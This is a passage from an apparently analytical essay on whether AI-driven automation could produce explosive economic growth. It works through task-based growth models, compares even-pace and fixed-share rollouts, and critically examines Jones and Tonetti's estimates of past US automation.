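The burst requires both software that can do the last human tasks and enough machines to run it. In the last year of the 50-year rollout, at σ = 1/2, machines must do about 20% more work in total than the year before for output to rise by 39%. If their total work stays the same, some machines must switch from other tasks to the new ones, and output rises by only 16%.

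Slower rollouts make this condition easier to meet. A 30-year rollout requires machine work to rise by about 34% in its last year, and a ten-year rollout requires it to more than double. The 20% required for a 50-year rollout is somewhat higher than China's peak growth of 15%. That rate seems achievable for an economy in which machines already do nearly all the work of building machines, though factories might have to begin expanding before the last tasks become automatable.

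Land could be a greater difficulty, because growth is back-loaded and the burst comes when the economy is already very large. In the 50-year rollout, output has risen 54-fold before the two explosive years begin. If output needed land in fixed proportion, growth would hit the 67-fold limit on built-up land during the first of those years. But over five decades, output per square kilometre only has to improve by about 0.8% a year to make room for the full hundredfold rise, so the constraint is fairly mild compared with the same limit in a sudden expansion.

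### Which century-long rollouts still end explosively

A century-long rollout that brings a hundredfold gain ends in explosive growth only if σ is about 0.35 or lower. At σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, growth is 29% in the second-last year and 36% in the last, so only the last year is explosive. If people keep 5% of tasks, peak growth falls to 16%. For it to reach 30%, they can keep no more than about 0.8%.

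This reply conflicts somewhat with Erdil and Besiroglu's view that σ is unlikely to be so low. At their preferred value of about 0.7, it works for a century-long rollout only if the total gain is much larger.

Larger gains can produce explosive growth at higher values of σ. If machines eventually perform every task, a century-long rollout needs a 226-fold gain to end with 30% growth at σ = 1/2, and about a 1,040-fold gain at σ = 2/3. A tenfold gain is not enough at any σ below 1.

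Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions about human preferences, in which σ is 0.7 and people keep a tenth of tasks, can also produce a late burst of growth. If machines take over 1% of tasks a year and automated work is unlimited, growth reaches 37% just before automation stops. But if each automated task becomes only a thousand times as productive, growth peaks at 14%. The size of the burst therefore depends almost entirely on automated work being practically unlimited, which is more plausible after a century of building machines than after a decade.

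Growth that stays below 30% throughout a rollout could still become explosive afterwards. Growth in the toy model stops after a hundredfold gain because the model leaves out investment and research, but the digital-workers argument would still apply.

The dates still matter for forecasts about this century. An even-pace rollout that began in 2026 would end in 2090 if it took 64 years, and in 2126 if it took a hundred. Any explosive growth at the end of the longer rollout would come too late to count towards Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast for 2100.

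## When a fixed share of the remaining tasks is automated each year

On a fixed-share path, machines take over the same share of the tasks people still do each year. Each year's batch is therefore smaller than the last, and people always have some tasks left, whereas an even-pace path finishes on a definite date. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth on a fixed-share path can stay steady and ordinary while machines come to do nearly everything. The growth rate depends on the automation rate, h, and on whether investors can build machines quickly enough to keep up. As before, figures without a cited source are original calculations.

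### Stronger labour, thinner capital

In this model, machines do a share β of many equally important tasks and people do the rest. The economy has K units of machines and other capital, which spread evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets K/β. Its L workers spread over the other tasks, so each of those gets L/(1−β). Output is then:

Y = [β × (K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β) × (L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

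When σ is 1/2, this simplifies to:

Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1−β)²/L)

Suppose there are ten units of capital and one of labour, and machines do half the tasks. Output is 3.6. If machines take over half of the remaining tasks, β rises to 75% and output rises to 8.4, with no added capital or labour. Each automated task now gets 13 units of capital instead of 20, while each human task gets four units of labour instead of two. Because labour was the scarce input, the gain from concentrating it is much larger than the loss from spreading capital over more tasks.

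Aghion and colleagues show that automation is equivalent to changing the quality of the two inputs. It multiplies labour by (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)), which rises as β rises, and capital by (1/β)^(1/(1−σ)), which falls. In the example, one worker goes from doing the work of 4 to doing the work of 16, while the ten units of capital go from the equivalent of 40 units to 18.

They call this result surprising, since one might expect automation to make capital more useful. Automation lets capital do more tasks, but it also spreads a given amount of capital over all of them, and the second effect is larger when σ is below 1. When σ is above 1, the result reverses, and automation acts like better capital. In Trammell and Korinek's description, the same mechanism makes capital a better complement to labour.

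Automation raises output only if capital per automated task, K/β, exceeds labour per human task, L/(1−β). Rich economies have so far had plenty of capital to meet this condition, but they may not if automation moves very fast.

### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Suppose machines take over the remaining tasks at a constant rate h, so that the share left to people, 1−β, shrinks exponentially at that rate. Effective labour, the number of workers times the quality term above, then grows at h/(1−σ) even if the number of workers stays constant. The multiplier on capital approaches 1, because once machines do nearly all tasks, there are few new ones to spread capital over.

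From then on, the economy behaves like a textbook one in which workers improve at a steady rate. People invest a fixed share of output in new machines. If the stock of machines falls behind effective labour, output per machine is high, so the same investment rate makes the stock grow faster. If the stock gets ahead, its growth slows. Machines and output therefore end up growing at the same rate as effective labour:

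Growth = h / (1−σ)

In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, people initially do every task and effective labour grows at 2% a year, so output growth also settles at 2%. If σ is 1/2, this corresponds to automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year (h = 1%). Machines then do 90% of tasks after 230 years and 99% after 460. Output still grows at 2% a year, so the growth rate alone would not show how many tasks had been automated.

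The division of income also looks ordinary. The capital share starts at zero and levels off at around a third, so labour still earns about two-thirds of national income even when it does almost none of the tasks. Aghion and colleagues attribute this to a process the economist William Baumol described in 1967, which also shrank farming's share of the economy. Machine work becomes so cheap that people spend little on it, however much they use.

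The capital share settles at (K/Y)^((σ−1)/σ), which is one third when σ is 1/2 and the capital stock is worth three years' output. In that case, the share rises only from 27% to 33% as machines go from doing 90% of tasks to 99%, even though output grows about 90-fold.

Automating more tasks raises the capital share, while accumulating more machines lowers it by making their work cheaper. On a fixed-share path, these two effects eventually cancel out. Aghion and colleagues take the path of automation as given and say that economists don't yet know enough to derive it. *Data-Driven Automation* derives it from the accumulation of data and reaches a different result. Machines in that model improve at the newest automated task about as fast as at the older ones, so automation raises the capital share more than cheaper machine work lowers it. In the limit, production runs entirely on capital. A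 low σ alone is therefore not enough to give a capital share of a third, which also depends on automation following the fixed-share path.

The model also assumes that automation is the only source of progress, which Aghion and colleagues consider too extreme. If existing machines improve as well, their work gets cheaper and the capital share falls further. Long-run growth stays at h/(1−σ), because people's tasks still limit output. To get closer to US data, Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that alternates between 30 years of fixed-share automation and 30 years with none, while technology improves by 0.4% a year throughout. This can produce periods of high capital share but slow growth, much as in the United States in recent decades.

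### The automation rate that 30% growth requires

The formula also works in reverse. Growth of 30% over a year is equivalent to a continuous rate of 26%, so h has to be 0.26 × (1−σ):

| σ | h needed for 30% growth | Time for human tasks to halve | Time to automate 90% of human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% | 3.8 years | 12.5 years |
| 0.5 | 13% | 5.3 years | 17.5 years |
| 0.7 | 8% | 9 years | 29 years |
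| 0.87 | 3.4% | 20 years | 67 years |

These values of h are also continuous rates. An h of 18% means machines take over about 17% of the tasks people still did at the start of the year, and an h of 13% means about 12%. For comparison, estimates by Jones and Tonetti imply a rate of under 2% a year for US private business since 1950.

If σ is 0.3, automating 90% of the remaining tasks gives growth of about 39% a year if it takes 10 years, about 12% if it takes 30, and about 3% if it takes 100. These rates match the earlier averages for a 27-fold gain because automating a fixed share of the remaining tasks each year gives the same percentage growth every year. The slow-rollout objection rests on the implicit assumption that automation follows such a path.

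Sustaining 30% growth requires automating the same share of the remaining tasks every year, which eventually becomes strange. At σ = 0.3, people have 1% of their original tasks left after 25 years and 0.01% after 50. By then output has risen about 500,000-fold, far more than the roughly hundredfold expansion of built-up land that Erdil and Besiroglu think possible. The fixed-share path never reaches full automation, but only because the model treats work as infinitely divisible. With a finite number of tasks, the last one is eventually automated. If there are a million, an h of 13% leaves one task after 105 years, and an h of 1% leaves one after about 1,400.

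New kinds of human work could slow this path by adding to the pool of human tasks as others are automated. Trammell and Korinek warn that extrapolating from the automation of today's listed tasks may substantially underestimate the distance to full automation, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, avoid this problem by defining tasks much more narrowly. In their view, a new job such as writing prompts for AI systems only recombines things people could already do, such as reading a text and judging whether it is good enough. Trammell and Korinek agree that people have a finite set of abilities, so new tasks can delay full automation but can't prevent it once machines have all those abilities.

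### What happens to the last tasks

Compare two economies that both automate 90% of tasks in 30 years. One does so at a fixed share of 7.4% of the remaining tasks a year, and the other at an even pace of 3% of the original tasks a year. If σ is 1/2 and machine work is unlimited, they develop as follows:

| Year | Tasks left, fixed share | Growth, fixed share | Tasks left, even pace | Growth, even pace |
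|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 17% | 97% | 6% |
| 15 | 32% | 17% | 55% | 11% |
| 25 | 15% | 17% | 25% | 25% |
| 30 | 10% | 17% | 10% | 69% |

After 30 years, both economies have automated the same tasks and have the same output, with 10% of tasks left. The even-pace economy automates the rest in another three years and four months, while the fixed-share economy needs another 30 years to get down to 1% and 30 more to get to 0.1%. In the long run, the two differ only in how quickly they automate these last tasks. In the even-pace economy, the share of remaining tasks automated each year rises from 3% in the first year to 23% in the thirtieth and 100% at the end.

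If machine work is unlimited, any rollout at an even pace produces explosive growth in its last eight years at σ = 1/2, or its last five at σ = 0.3, even if the whole rollout takes centuries. The century-long rollout in the earlier toy model did not reach 30% growth at σ = 1/2 because its machines were only a hundred times as productive as people, which limited how much automating the last tasks could add.

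Korinek and Suh link the path of automation to the amount of computation each task requires. They assume that the computation required by the hardest task machines can do grows exponentially, as computing power has. If there is no limit to how much computation a task can require, and each tenfold increase in capability automates the same share of the remaining tasks, the economy follows a fixed-share path. If there is a hardest task, and tasks are spread evenly below it on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase automates the same number of tasks, and the path is even-paced.

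The first of these assumptions also shows what a high h would require. Korinek and Suh mention two historical trends: chip performance has doubled about every two years, and the computation used in leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. For h to reach 13%, each tenfold increase in computation must automate 58% of the remaining tasks at the slower trend, but only 20% at the faster one. Explosive growth on a fixed-share path is therefore possible without an implausibly narrow range of task difficulty, provided that computation keeps growing at roughly its recent pace.

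### The race between automation and machine-building

In the even-pace economy, the growth rate given by the table's formula becomes infinite as the last task is automated. No real economy could grow that fast, because the machines have to be built. In a footnote to their chapter, Aghion and colleagues credit the economist Pascual Restrepo and warn that the formula also fails on a fixed-share path if h is too high relative to investment. The capital share can then approach 100%, and the economy behaves as though capital were its only input.

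Suppose an economy has one unit of capital and one of labour, with σ at 1/2. When machines can do half of all tasks, output is 2. If they become able to do three-quarters of tasks, using them for all of those tasks would reduce output to 1.6, because there are too few machines. Firms would instead keep people on some of the tasks that machines could do, and output would stay at 2. Further automation would not raise output until the economy had more machines.

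According to Korinek and Suh, automation stops raising output once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K+L), whatever σ is. Their calibrated economy starts with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, so an immediate jump to 82% would raise output, but a larger jump would not raise it further.

How much automation an economy can use therefore depends on how fast it builds machines. When machines do everything at the margin, the stock of machines grows at the investment rate times output per machine, minus wear and tear. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, a machine produces half its own value each year, and a tenth of the stock wears out. The high return leads savers to invest 56% of output, so the stock grows 18% a year. The result depends heavily on this very large rise in saving, because investing 20% of output would only replace the machines that wear out.

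Long-run growth on a fixed-share path is the smaller of two numbers, h/(1−σ) and the fastest rate at which machines can multiply. The next table applies Korinek and Suh's results at σ = 1/2, in continuous rates:

| h | Output growth | Wage growth | Limit on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | Automation |
| 9% | 18% | 18% | Both |
| 13% | 18% | 10% | Machine-building |
| 20% | 18% | 0% | Machine-building |

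An h of 13% would be enough for 30% growth if machines could keep up, but here it produces no more growth than an h of 9%. In this calibration, no speed of automation produces 30% growth. This obstacle is weaker than it may seem, because the calibration holds the productivity of machines constant, and a third more output per machine would raise the ceiling to 30%.

Between 9% and 18%, wages keep rising but more slowly than output, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Korinek and Suh write that the labour share "converges to one" in this range, but this appears to be a slip for the capital share, since their own formula for wages implies the opposite. Above 18%, automation permanently outpaces machine-building, and growth is as fast as under full automation even though some tasks still need people. This is Trammell and Korinek's exception.

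In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the outcome depends heavily on whether automation is ever completed. When h, the share of remaining tasks automated each year, is 1%, output grows at about 2% a year indefinitely. When all tasks are instead automated at an even pace over 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, and growth settles at 18% a year. When automation takes only five years, wages collapse in about year three, and growth also settles at 18%.

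They also simulate a mixed case, in which AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. At first, AI automates tasks faster than machines are built to do them, and wages collapse. Around year nine, enough machines have accumulated that labour becomes scarce again. Wages recover, and growth slows to the pace at which the remaining tasks are automated. A few years of very fast growth early in a rollout would therefore be poor evidence that growth will stay fast.

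Even slow automation can outpace the accumulation of machines if that accumulation stalls. Korinek and Suh add natural resources in fixed supply that earn 10% of income, and keep h at 1%. Each new machine then adds less output than the one before, because all machines share the same resources. Wages peak after about ten years. By year 25, automation has overtaken the accumulation of machines, which eventually stops. Output then stagnates, because automation is the only technological progress in this version. Trammell and Korinek's result that fixed resources only dampen growth depends on technology continuing to improve.

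### How fast automation must be to keep feedback strong

The same race affects the feedback from AI research to growth. AI does part of the research that produces better AI, which then does more research. The strength of this loop depends on how much a 1% increase in AI labour adds to research. If people still do some essential research tasks and σ is below 1, each doubling of AI labour adds less than the one before. Automating more research tasks counteracts this.

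Davidson and colleagues derive how fast automation must be to keep AI's marginal contribution from shrinking, however abundant AI becomes. The ratio of human to automated tasks must fall at least 1−σ times as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour.

Take σ = 1/2 and a research sector in which AI does half the tasks and there is four times as much AI labour as human labour. By the formula for income shares in Aghion and colleagues' model, AI's share is 20%, which means that 1% more AI labour raises total research effort by 0.2%. Now let AI labour double every year. To satisfy the condition, the ratio of human to automated tasks must fall by a factor of √2, or about 29%, every year. AI must do 59% of tasks after one year, 67% after two and 97% after ten. Slower automation has very different results:

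| Automation over the ten years | Tasks automated at the end | AI's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.02% |
| 5% of remaining tasks a year | 70% | 0.1% |
| 20% of remaining tasks a year | 95% | 7% |
| Just fast enough for the condition | 97% | 20% |

The share of tasks automated differs by only about two percentage points between the last two rows, but AI's marginal contribution is almost three times as large in the last row. With automation at 5% a year, AI labour rises about a thousandfold, and by the end adding more of it makes almost no difference. In that case, slow automation both delays the feedback and weakens it.

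The speed condition is the same algebra as one that Aghion and colleagues derived for the whole economy. They asked when the capital share stays constant. In terms of σ, their answer is:

Growth of β = (1−β) × (1−σ) × growth of K/L

Dividing both sides by 1−β turns the left side into the growth rate of β/(1−β), the ratio of automated to human tasks:

Growth of β/(1−β) = (1−σ) × growth of K/L

The speed condition is Aghion and colleagues' condition with capital replaced by AI labour and "equals" replaced by "is at least". They called their version a knife-edge because the capital share stays constant only at exactly the speed it specifies. The speed condition sets a minimum, so faster automation also satisfies it.

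Their simulation keeps the capital share constant for 150 years while technology improves by 2% a year. Growth rises at an increasing rate but is still no higher than 5% at the end. Output grows at the rate of technological progress plus the growth rate of capital times the share of tasks that machines do. If capital grows as fast as output, 2% technological progress yields 4% growth when machines do half the tasks and 20% when they do 90%. Growth can't reach 30% until they do at least 92%. Because the condition includes the growth rate of capital, automation has to speed up as growth does.

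Aghion and colleagues also apply their model to research, with a parameter φ for how much existing ideas help people find new ones. If φ is above zero and machines do all the research, output becomes infinite in finite time. If machines take over a fixed share h of the remaining research tasks each year, and the number of researchers is constant, growth instead settles at h/[(1−σ)(1−φ)]. With φ and σ both at 1/2 and h at 2%, that is 8% a year.

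Machines then multiply at 8% a year while effective human research labour grows at only 4%, so people remain the bottleneck. Doubling h, the share of remaining tasks automated each year, doesn't help the economy meet the speed condition, because it also doubles growth and the speed required. Growth never explodes at any constant h, although it would in the same economy with full automation.

The same example shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary for 30% growth. Davidson and colleagues call growth explosive if it keeps accelerating, whatever its level. In the example, growth never accelerates in the long run, but an h of about 6.6% is enough to hold it at 30%, half the rate required when automation affects only production. But a φ of 1/2 is optimistic, since the estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies a value well below zero. Growth can also keep accelerating if AI's share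 falls somewhat, as long as the feedback starts out stronger than it needs to be.

Automation at the minimum speed produces explosive growth only if the combined feedback initially outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That speed maintains the feedback's strength but doesn't increase it, so if the feedback starts too weak, automation must go faster than the minimum.

The condition also fails eventually if some tasks can never be automated. If AI now does half of all research tasks and people will always do 5%, the ratio of human to automated tasks can fall at most 19-fold. At σ = 1/2, that fall compensates for a 361-fold increase in AI labour, which takes about eight and a half years if AI labour doubles annually. At σ = 0.3, it compensates for a 67-fold increase, which takes about six years. Growth could still become extremely fast in that time, but the feedback would weaken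 afterwards.

Recent hardware trends suggest that the required speed is high. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. This capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If this continues and the number of human researchers stays the same, the ratio of human to automated tasks must fall by 34% a year at σ = 1/2 and by 44% a year at σ = 0.3.

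On an even-pace path, this ratio falls most slowly when half the tasks are automated. The rollout would have to take less than ten years at σ = 1/2, or less than seven at σ = 0.3, to meet the condition at that point. Better software would add to effective AI labour and so require a faster rollout. A slow rollout might relax the requirement, since companies may buy fewer chips if AI can do less with them.

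An even-paced rollout over a century meets the condition at its midpoint only if AI labour grows by no more than about 8% a year relative to human labour. If AI labour grows faster, its marginal contribution shrinks in the middle decades but recovers near the end, as the last human tasks disappear. On a fixed-share path with the same growth in AI labour, the marginal contribution recovers only if the automation rate rises.

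## What seventy years of automation did to US growth

The United States since 1950 is a real example of a slow rollout. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 70% of the tasks that people in American businesses did in 1950. Yet growth in income per person has stayed close to 2% a year. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they try to work out how much of this growth came from automation. As before, figures without a cited source are original calculations.

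### How Jones and Tonetti measured automation

They use a task model with σ = 0.3, in which machines and people can both do any task but differ in how well they do it. Productivity rises when machines get better at their tasks, when people get better at theirs, or when something else improves, such as the quality of products. Data on output, the amounts of capital and labour, and the income each earns come from official accounts. The data cover private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four narrower industries from 1987 to 2017.

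No official source records which tasks machines did in which year, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. The automated share is the average of these estimates across tasks. In private business, it rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

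These shares imply that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The rate barely changed, averaging 1.6% before 1975, 1.9% from then until 2000, and 1.7% since. The US economy has therefore stayed close to a fixed-share path. If machines had kept taking over as many tasks each year as they did between 1950 and 1975, they would have taken over the last one in about 2026, and growth would already have exceeded 5% a year by 2000.

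### Where the growth came from

Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of capital and labour, grew by 1.2% a year in private business between 1950 and 2023. Most of the gap between this and the 2% growth in income comes from investment and education, which the official accounts measure separately.

Jones and Tonetti estimate automation's part in the 1.2% by starting from labour's effective productivity, which rose by 2.3% a year. At an automation rate of 1.7% and σ = 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks added 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points a year, to that growth. That leaves roughly −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and for all other progress. Machines getting better at their tasks must then account for essentially all of the 1.2%. Since capital earned only 35% of income, machines had to improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year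 faster than people. The gap is at least 3 points in every sector they study.

The accounts show little improvement in people because they have already removed the gains from education. Jones and Tonetti say that today's college graduates are probably not much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than graduates were in 1950.

The official accounts provide supporting evidence that doesn't rely on the language model. They imply that the effective productivity of capital in private business fell by about 1% a year. Machines clearly did not get worse over those decades, but the model by Aghion and colleagues predicts such a fall when automation spreads capital over more tasks.

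### Why the switch itself adds nothing

Suppose a firm pays a worker $20 to do a job that a machine could do for $25. Machines improve until the cost falls to $20, and the firm switches, saving nothing at first. If the machine then becomes 3.6% more productive each year and costs the same to rent, the job costs about $10 after 20 years. The entire saving comes after the switch, but the firm had to switch to get it.

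The same holds across the economy when machines improve smoothly, so Jones and Tonetti say that one answer to how much growth comes from automation is zero. They compare the question to asking how much growth comes from new companies. Apple and Google contribute almost nothing if a company counts as new only in its first year, but a great deal if every company founded since 1900 counts as new.

To include the later gains, they calculate what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines still improve at their historical pace, but only at the tasks they already did. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%, and further improvements hardly affect total output. At least 87% of productivity growth after 1950 disappears, and productivity rises by about 12% over the whole period instead of 2.4-fold.

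This calculation assumes that people would have improved no faster without automation. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would presumably have shifted, so other sources might have made up some of the lost growth.

The results vary considerably by sector. The last two columns are minimum estimates:

| Sector | Automation rate | Productivity growth | Machines' improvement relative to people | Growth lost if automation stops |
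|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 1.2% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 4.2% | 12.8% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.6% | 1.7% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software | 3.2% | 1.8% | 3.8 points | 50% |

For the last four industries, the loss is smaller partly because automation stops in 1987 instead of 1950, so lost growth has less time to build up. Computers grew fast without relying mainly on automation. Their productivity rose by 12.8% a year, and stopping automation would have removed only about a fifth of that growth, because other improvements were so rapid. In most of the economy, improvements other than automation added little.

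### The speed that 30% growth would require

On a fixed-share path with σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, nearly eleven times the measured rate. At 18%, the automation that took American businesses 73 years would take seven. Even the computer industry, which has the highest rate in the table, automated less than a quarter as fast.

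On a fixed-share path, growth is proportional to the automation rate, so raising growth elevenfold means automating eleven times as fast, whatever σ is. This holds if automation produced nearly all past growth. If it produced only half, and other progress continued at its old pace, automation would have to speed up about twentyfold.

The historical record is also evidence about σ. Erdil and Besiroglu prefer a value of about 0.7. At that value, an automation rate of 1.7% would alone have raised labour's effective productivity by 5.7% a year, far more than it actually rose. To match the record, everything else that affects this productivity would have had to lower it by more than 3% a year. In an earlier draft, from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti report that σ = 0.75 would require a decline of at least 4.3% a year. Such declines are hard to believe in an economy whose schools, medicines and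 management methods were improving. Either σ is well below 0.7 or the measured automation rate is much too high.

### A hundred million times more computing power

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desktops as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. The number of transistors grew by more than 40% a year for half a century, while US income per person less than tripled. Although computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

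Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in private business rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, the collapse in the price of computing should have raised that share. With σ at 0.3 and the share at 3%, unlimited free computing would raise output by only about 1.3% if people used it solely for the tasks computers already do.

This suggests that cheaper AI need not bring fast growth either. The price of "intelligence" from language models has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to a journal abstract reproduced by Taylor (2026) in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*. The effect on growth depends on how many new tasks the lower price allows machines to take over.

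Jones's point applies to more than computers. In the passage of the essay that Conversable Economist quotes, he lists electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet among the inventions of the past 150 years. Many also automated part of research by providing better scientific tools, yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy.

However, nobody can observe what growth would have been without these inventions. In his February 2026 slides, Jones suggests that they may have kept growth from slowing. The 87% result also supports this, and recent growth has been slower. Output per hour grew 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% a year since, according to *Will AI be the next growth engine* (2025) from ITIF, a US technology-policy think tank. Automation could therefore have a large effect even while growth stays steady. If older sources of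 progress keep running out, AI might also only replace them, which Jones considers pessimistic but possible.

The weak-link argument can also make partial automation look less valuable than it is. In slides from May 2026, Jones says making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the links are equally important tasks and σ is 0.3, output would roughly double if workers stayed in their old jobs, but would rise about fifteenfold if everyone whose task was automated could move to the remaining three. Over several decades, many of them would probably move.

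### How reliable the automation rate is

Everything specific to automation in these accounts depends on the language model's answers. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement" and, in their January draft, the key "weak link" in the results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to estimate its margin of error, but the March version doesn't include one. The published prompt for car manufacturing also tells the model to consider "the fraction of farms that have automated the task", apparently a leftover from the agriculture prompt.

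The list of tasks matters as much as the answers about each one, because every task counts equally in the average. If a list of 100 tasks left out another 36 that people did in both 1950 and 2023, adding them would cut the measured rate from 1.7% to less than 0.9%. Management, care and other loosely defined work would be easy to under-count, especially because the prompts tell the model not to neglect tasks that machines now do completely.

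Halving the automation rate removes most of the paper's main result. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks then adds only 1.2 percentage points a year to their effective productivity. People's own improvement and other progress could account for up to 1.1 points, almost as much as total productivity growth. The minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti leave the corresponding entry for lost growth blank.

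Changing σ has a smaller but still large effect. At σ = 0.1, stopping automation in 1950 removes at least 57% of later productivity growth. At σ = 0.5, it removes 134%, so productivity would have fallen. The January draft used 0.5 as its main case and concluded that automation was behind essentially all productivity growth. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, gives automation's share as "around half". By July, Bayesian Investor's critical blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gave the paper's value for σ as 0.2. At that value and the same automation rate, stopping automation would remove between 57% and 87% of later productivity growth.

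Automation's share of past growth is thus quite uncertain, but its past speed is less so. In official accounts, labour's effective productivity grew by about 2.3% a year. If people and everything else did not get worse, automation cannot have contributed more than that. This limits the automation rate to about 1.6% a year at σ = 0.3, just below the language model's estimate, and to about 2.3% even at σ = 0. No plausible error in the language model's answers could therefore mean that the past rate was close to 18%.

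These limits also depend on the assumption that the tasks machines took over used at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti justify it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at what people find hard, such as complex calculations, and badly at what people find easy, such as walking. Firms would then first automate the work at which people are slow and expensive. Nobody has yet tested this assumption directly, but if the automated tasks had used only half as much labour as the average remaining task, the limit at σ = 0.3 would still be little more than 3% a year.

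### Work that did not exist in 1950

The task list is fixed, and the prompts require every task to have existed in 1950 and to exist today. Jones and Tonetti recognise that people now do things they didn't do then, such as repairing computers and entering data into spreadsheets. They treat these as new procedures for old tasks, just as using an ox and plough, and later a GPS-guided tractor, were new ways to till the soil. They also tried a version of the model in which new products can require new tasks, but found that it was much more complicated and made many of the same predictions.

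This simplification could make past automation look faster than it was. If the economy has added 20 new human tasks for every 100 on the original list, the human share has shrunk by about 1% a year rather than 1.7%. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the US economic think tank EIG, argues that when some of a job's tasks disappear, the remaining tasks may expand and new ones may replace those lost. For example, a bank clerk who no longer counts cash may spend more time advising customers.

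### Whether the past predicts AI

Bayesian Investor accepts that automation proceeded steadily in the past but expects AI to accelerate it. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, from systems that learn a single task to systems whose learning transfers between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040.

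The objection has some force because the steady rate of 1.7% is an average over many separate inventions, each of which replaced a limited range of work. Combine harvesters could thresh grain but not type letters, so engineers had to invent another machine for each new kind of task. A system that could learn most tasks would not need a new invention each time, and the historical data don't show that it would spread at the old pace. The rate has also varied between industries, from under 1% in retail in recent years to over 4% in software, where it has risen substantially.

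AI could also add to output immediately when it takes over a task, whereas switching to machines normally adds nothing at first. If a new model suddenly does a task for a tenth of what a person costs, firms save 90% on that task as soon as they adopt it. Jones and Tonetti note that such an initial jump occurs when automation isn't smooth. A series of these jumps could raise output earlier than their accounting of the past suggests, though the tasks still left to workers would limit the total gain.

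But Bayesian Investor's timetable is mostly a forecast. It is based partly on a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which shows that the length of tasks AI can complete is increasing rapidly. The blog assumes that this pattern extends from cognitive to physical work. That may be right, but once a machine can do a job, it can still take years to spread across the economy. Jones's May slides give the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

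## Whether slow automation speeds itself up

The historical automation rate of 1.7% a year may not last. Automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research makes machines good enough to take over more tasks. A rollout that starts slowly could therefore finish quickly, even without a dramatic breakthrough. How soon this happens depends on how strongly each round of this feedback loop drives the next and how fast the loop is already running. In one recent model, growth takes nearly 40 years to explode even under extreme assumptions, while in another it explodes within six years. As before, figures without a cited source are original calculations.

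### If automation follows past patterns

Jones and Tonetti extend their account of past US growth into a model of the future. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which adds to a single stock of ideas. Ideas get harder to find, so research spending has to grow by 3% a year to keep the stock growing by 1%. Each 1% increase in the stock makes machines about 4.1% better at their tasks, but makes people only 0.5% better at theirs. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people, so the automation rate is a result of the model. The model sets σ to 0.3 and population growth to 1% a year.

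The simulation starts in 2020, with income per person growing at 2% a year. Growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth, which is an average of about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year.

Jones and Tonetti ran this simulation with three endings. As in their simpler examples, growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task and falls to 0.5% a year if people keep some tasks forever (3% in this simulation). If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth climbs slowly towards 19% a year.

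For the first 75 years, the three paths are indistinguishable. All three use the same fit to US data since 1950 and differ only in how hard the last few tasks are to automate, which makes little difference while people still do many other tasks. In this model, then, we could learn very little from decades of ordinary growth about whether an explosion is coming.

### If all machines improve as fast as computers

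Jones and Tonetti also simulate a break with the past, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Each 1% increase in ideas makes machines about 10% better, and machines initially take over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth is about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is possible only because the model has no limits on land or energy.

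In slides from May 2026, Jones calls this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere" and gives somewhat higher figures:

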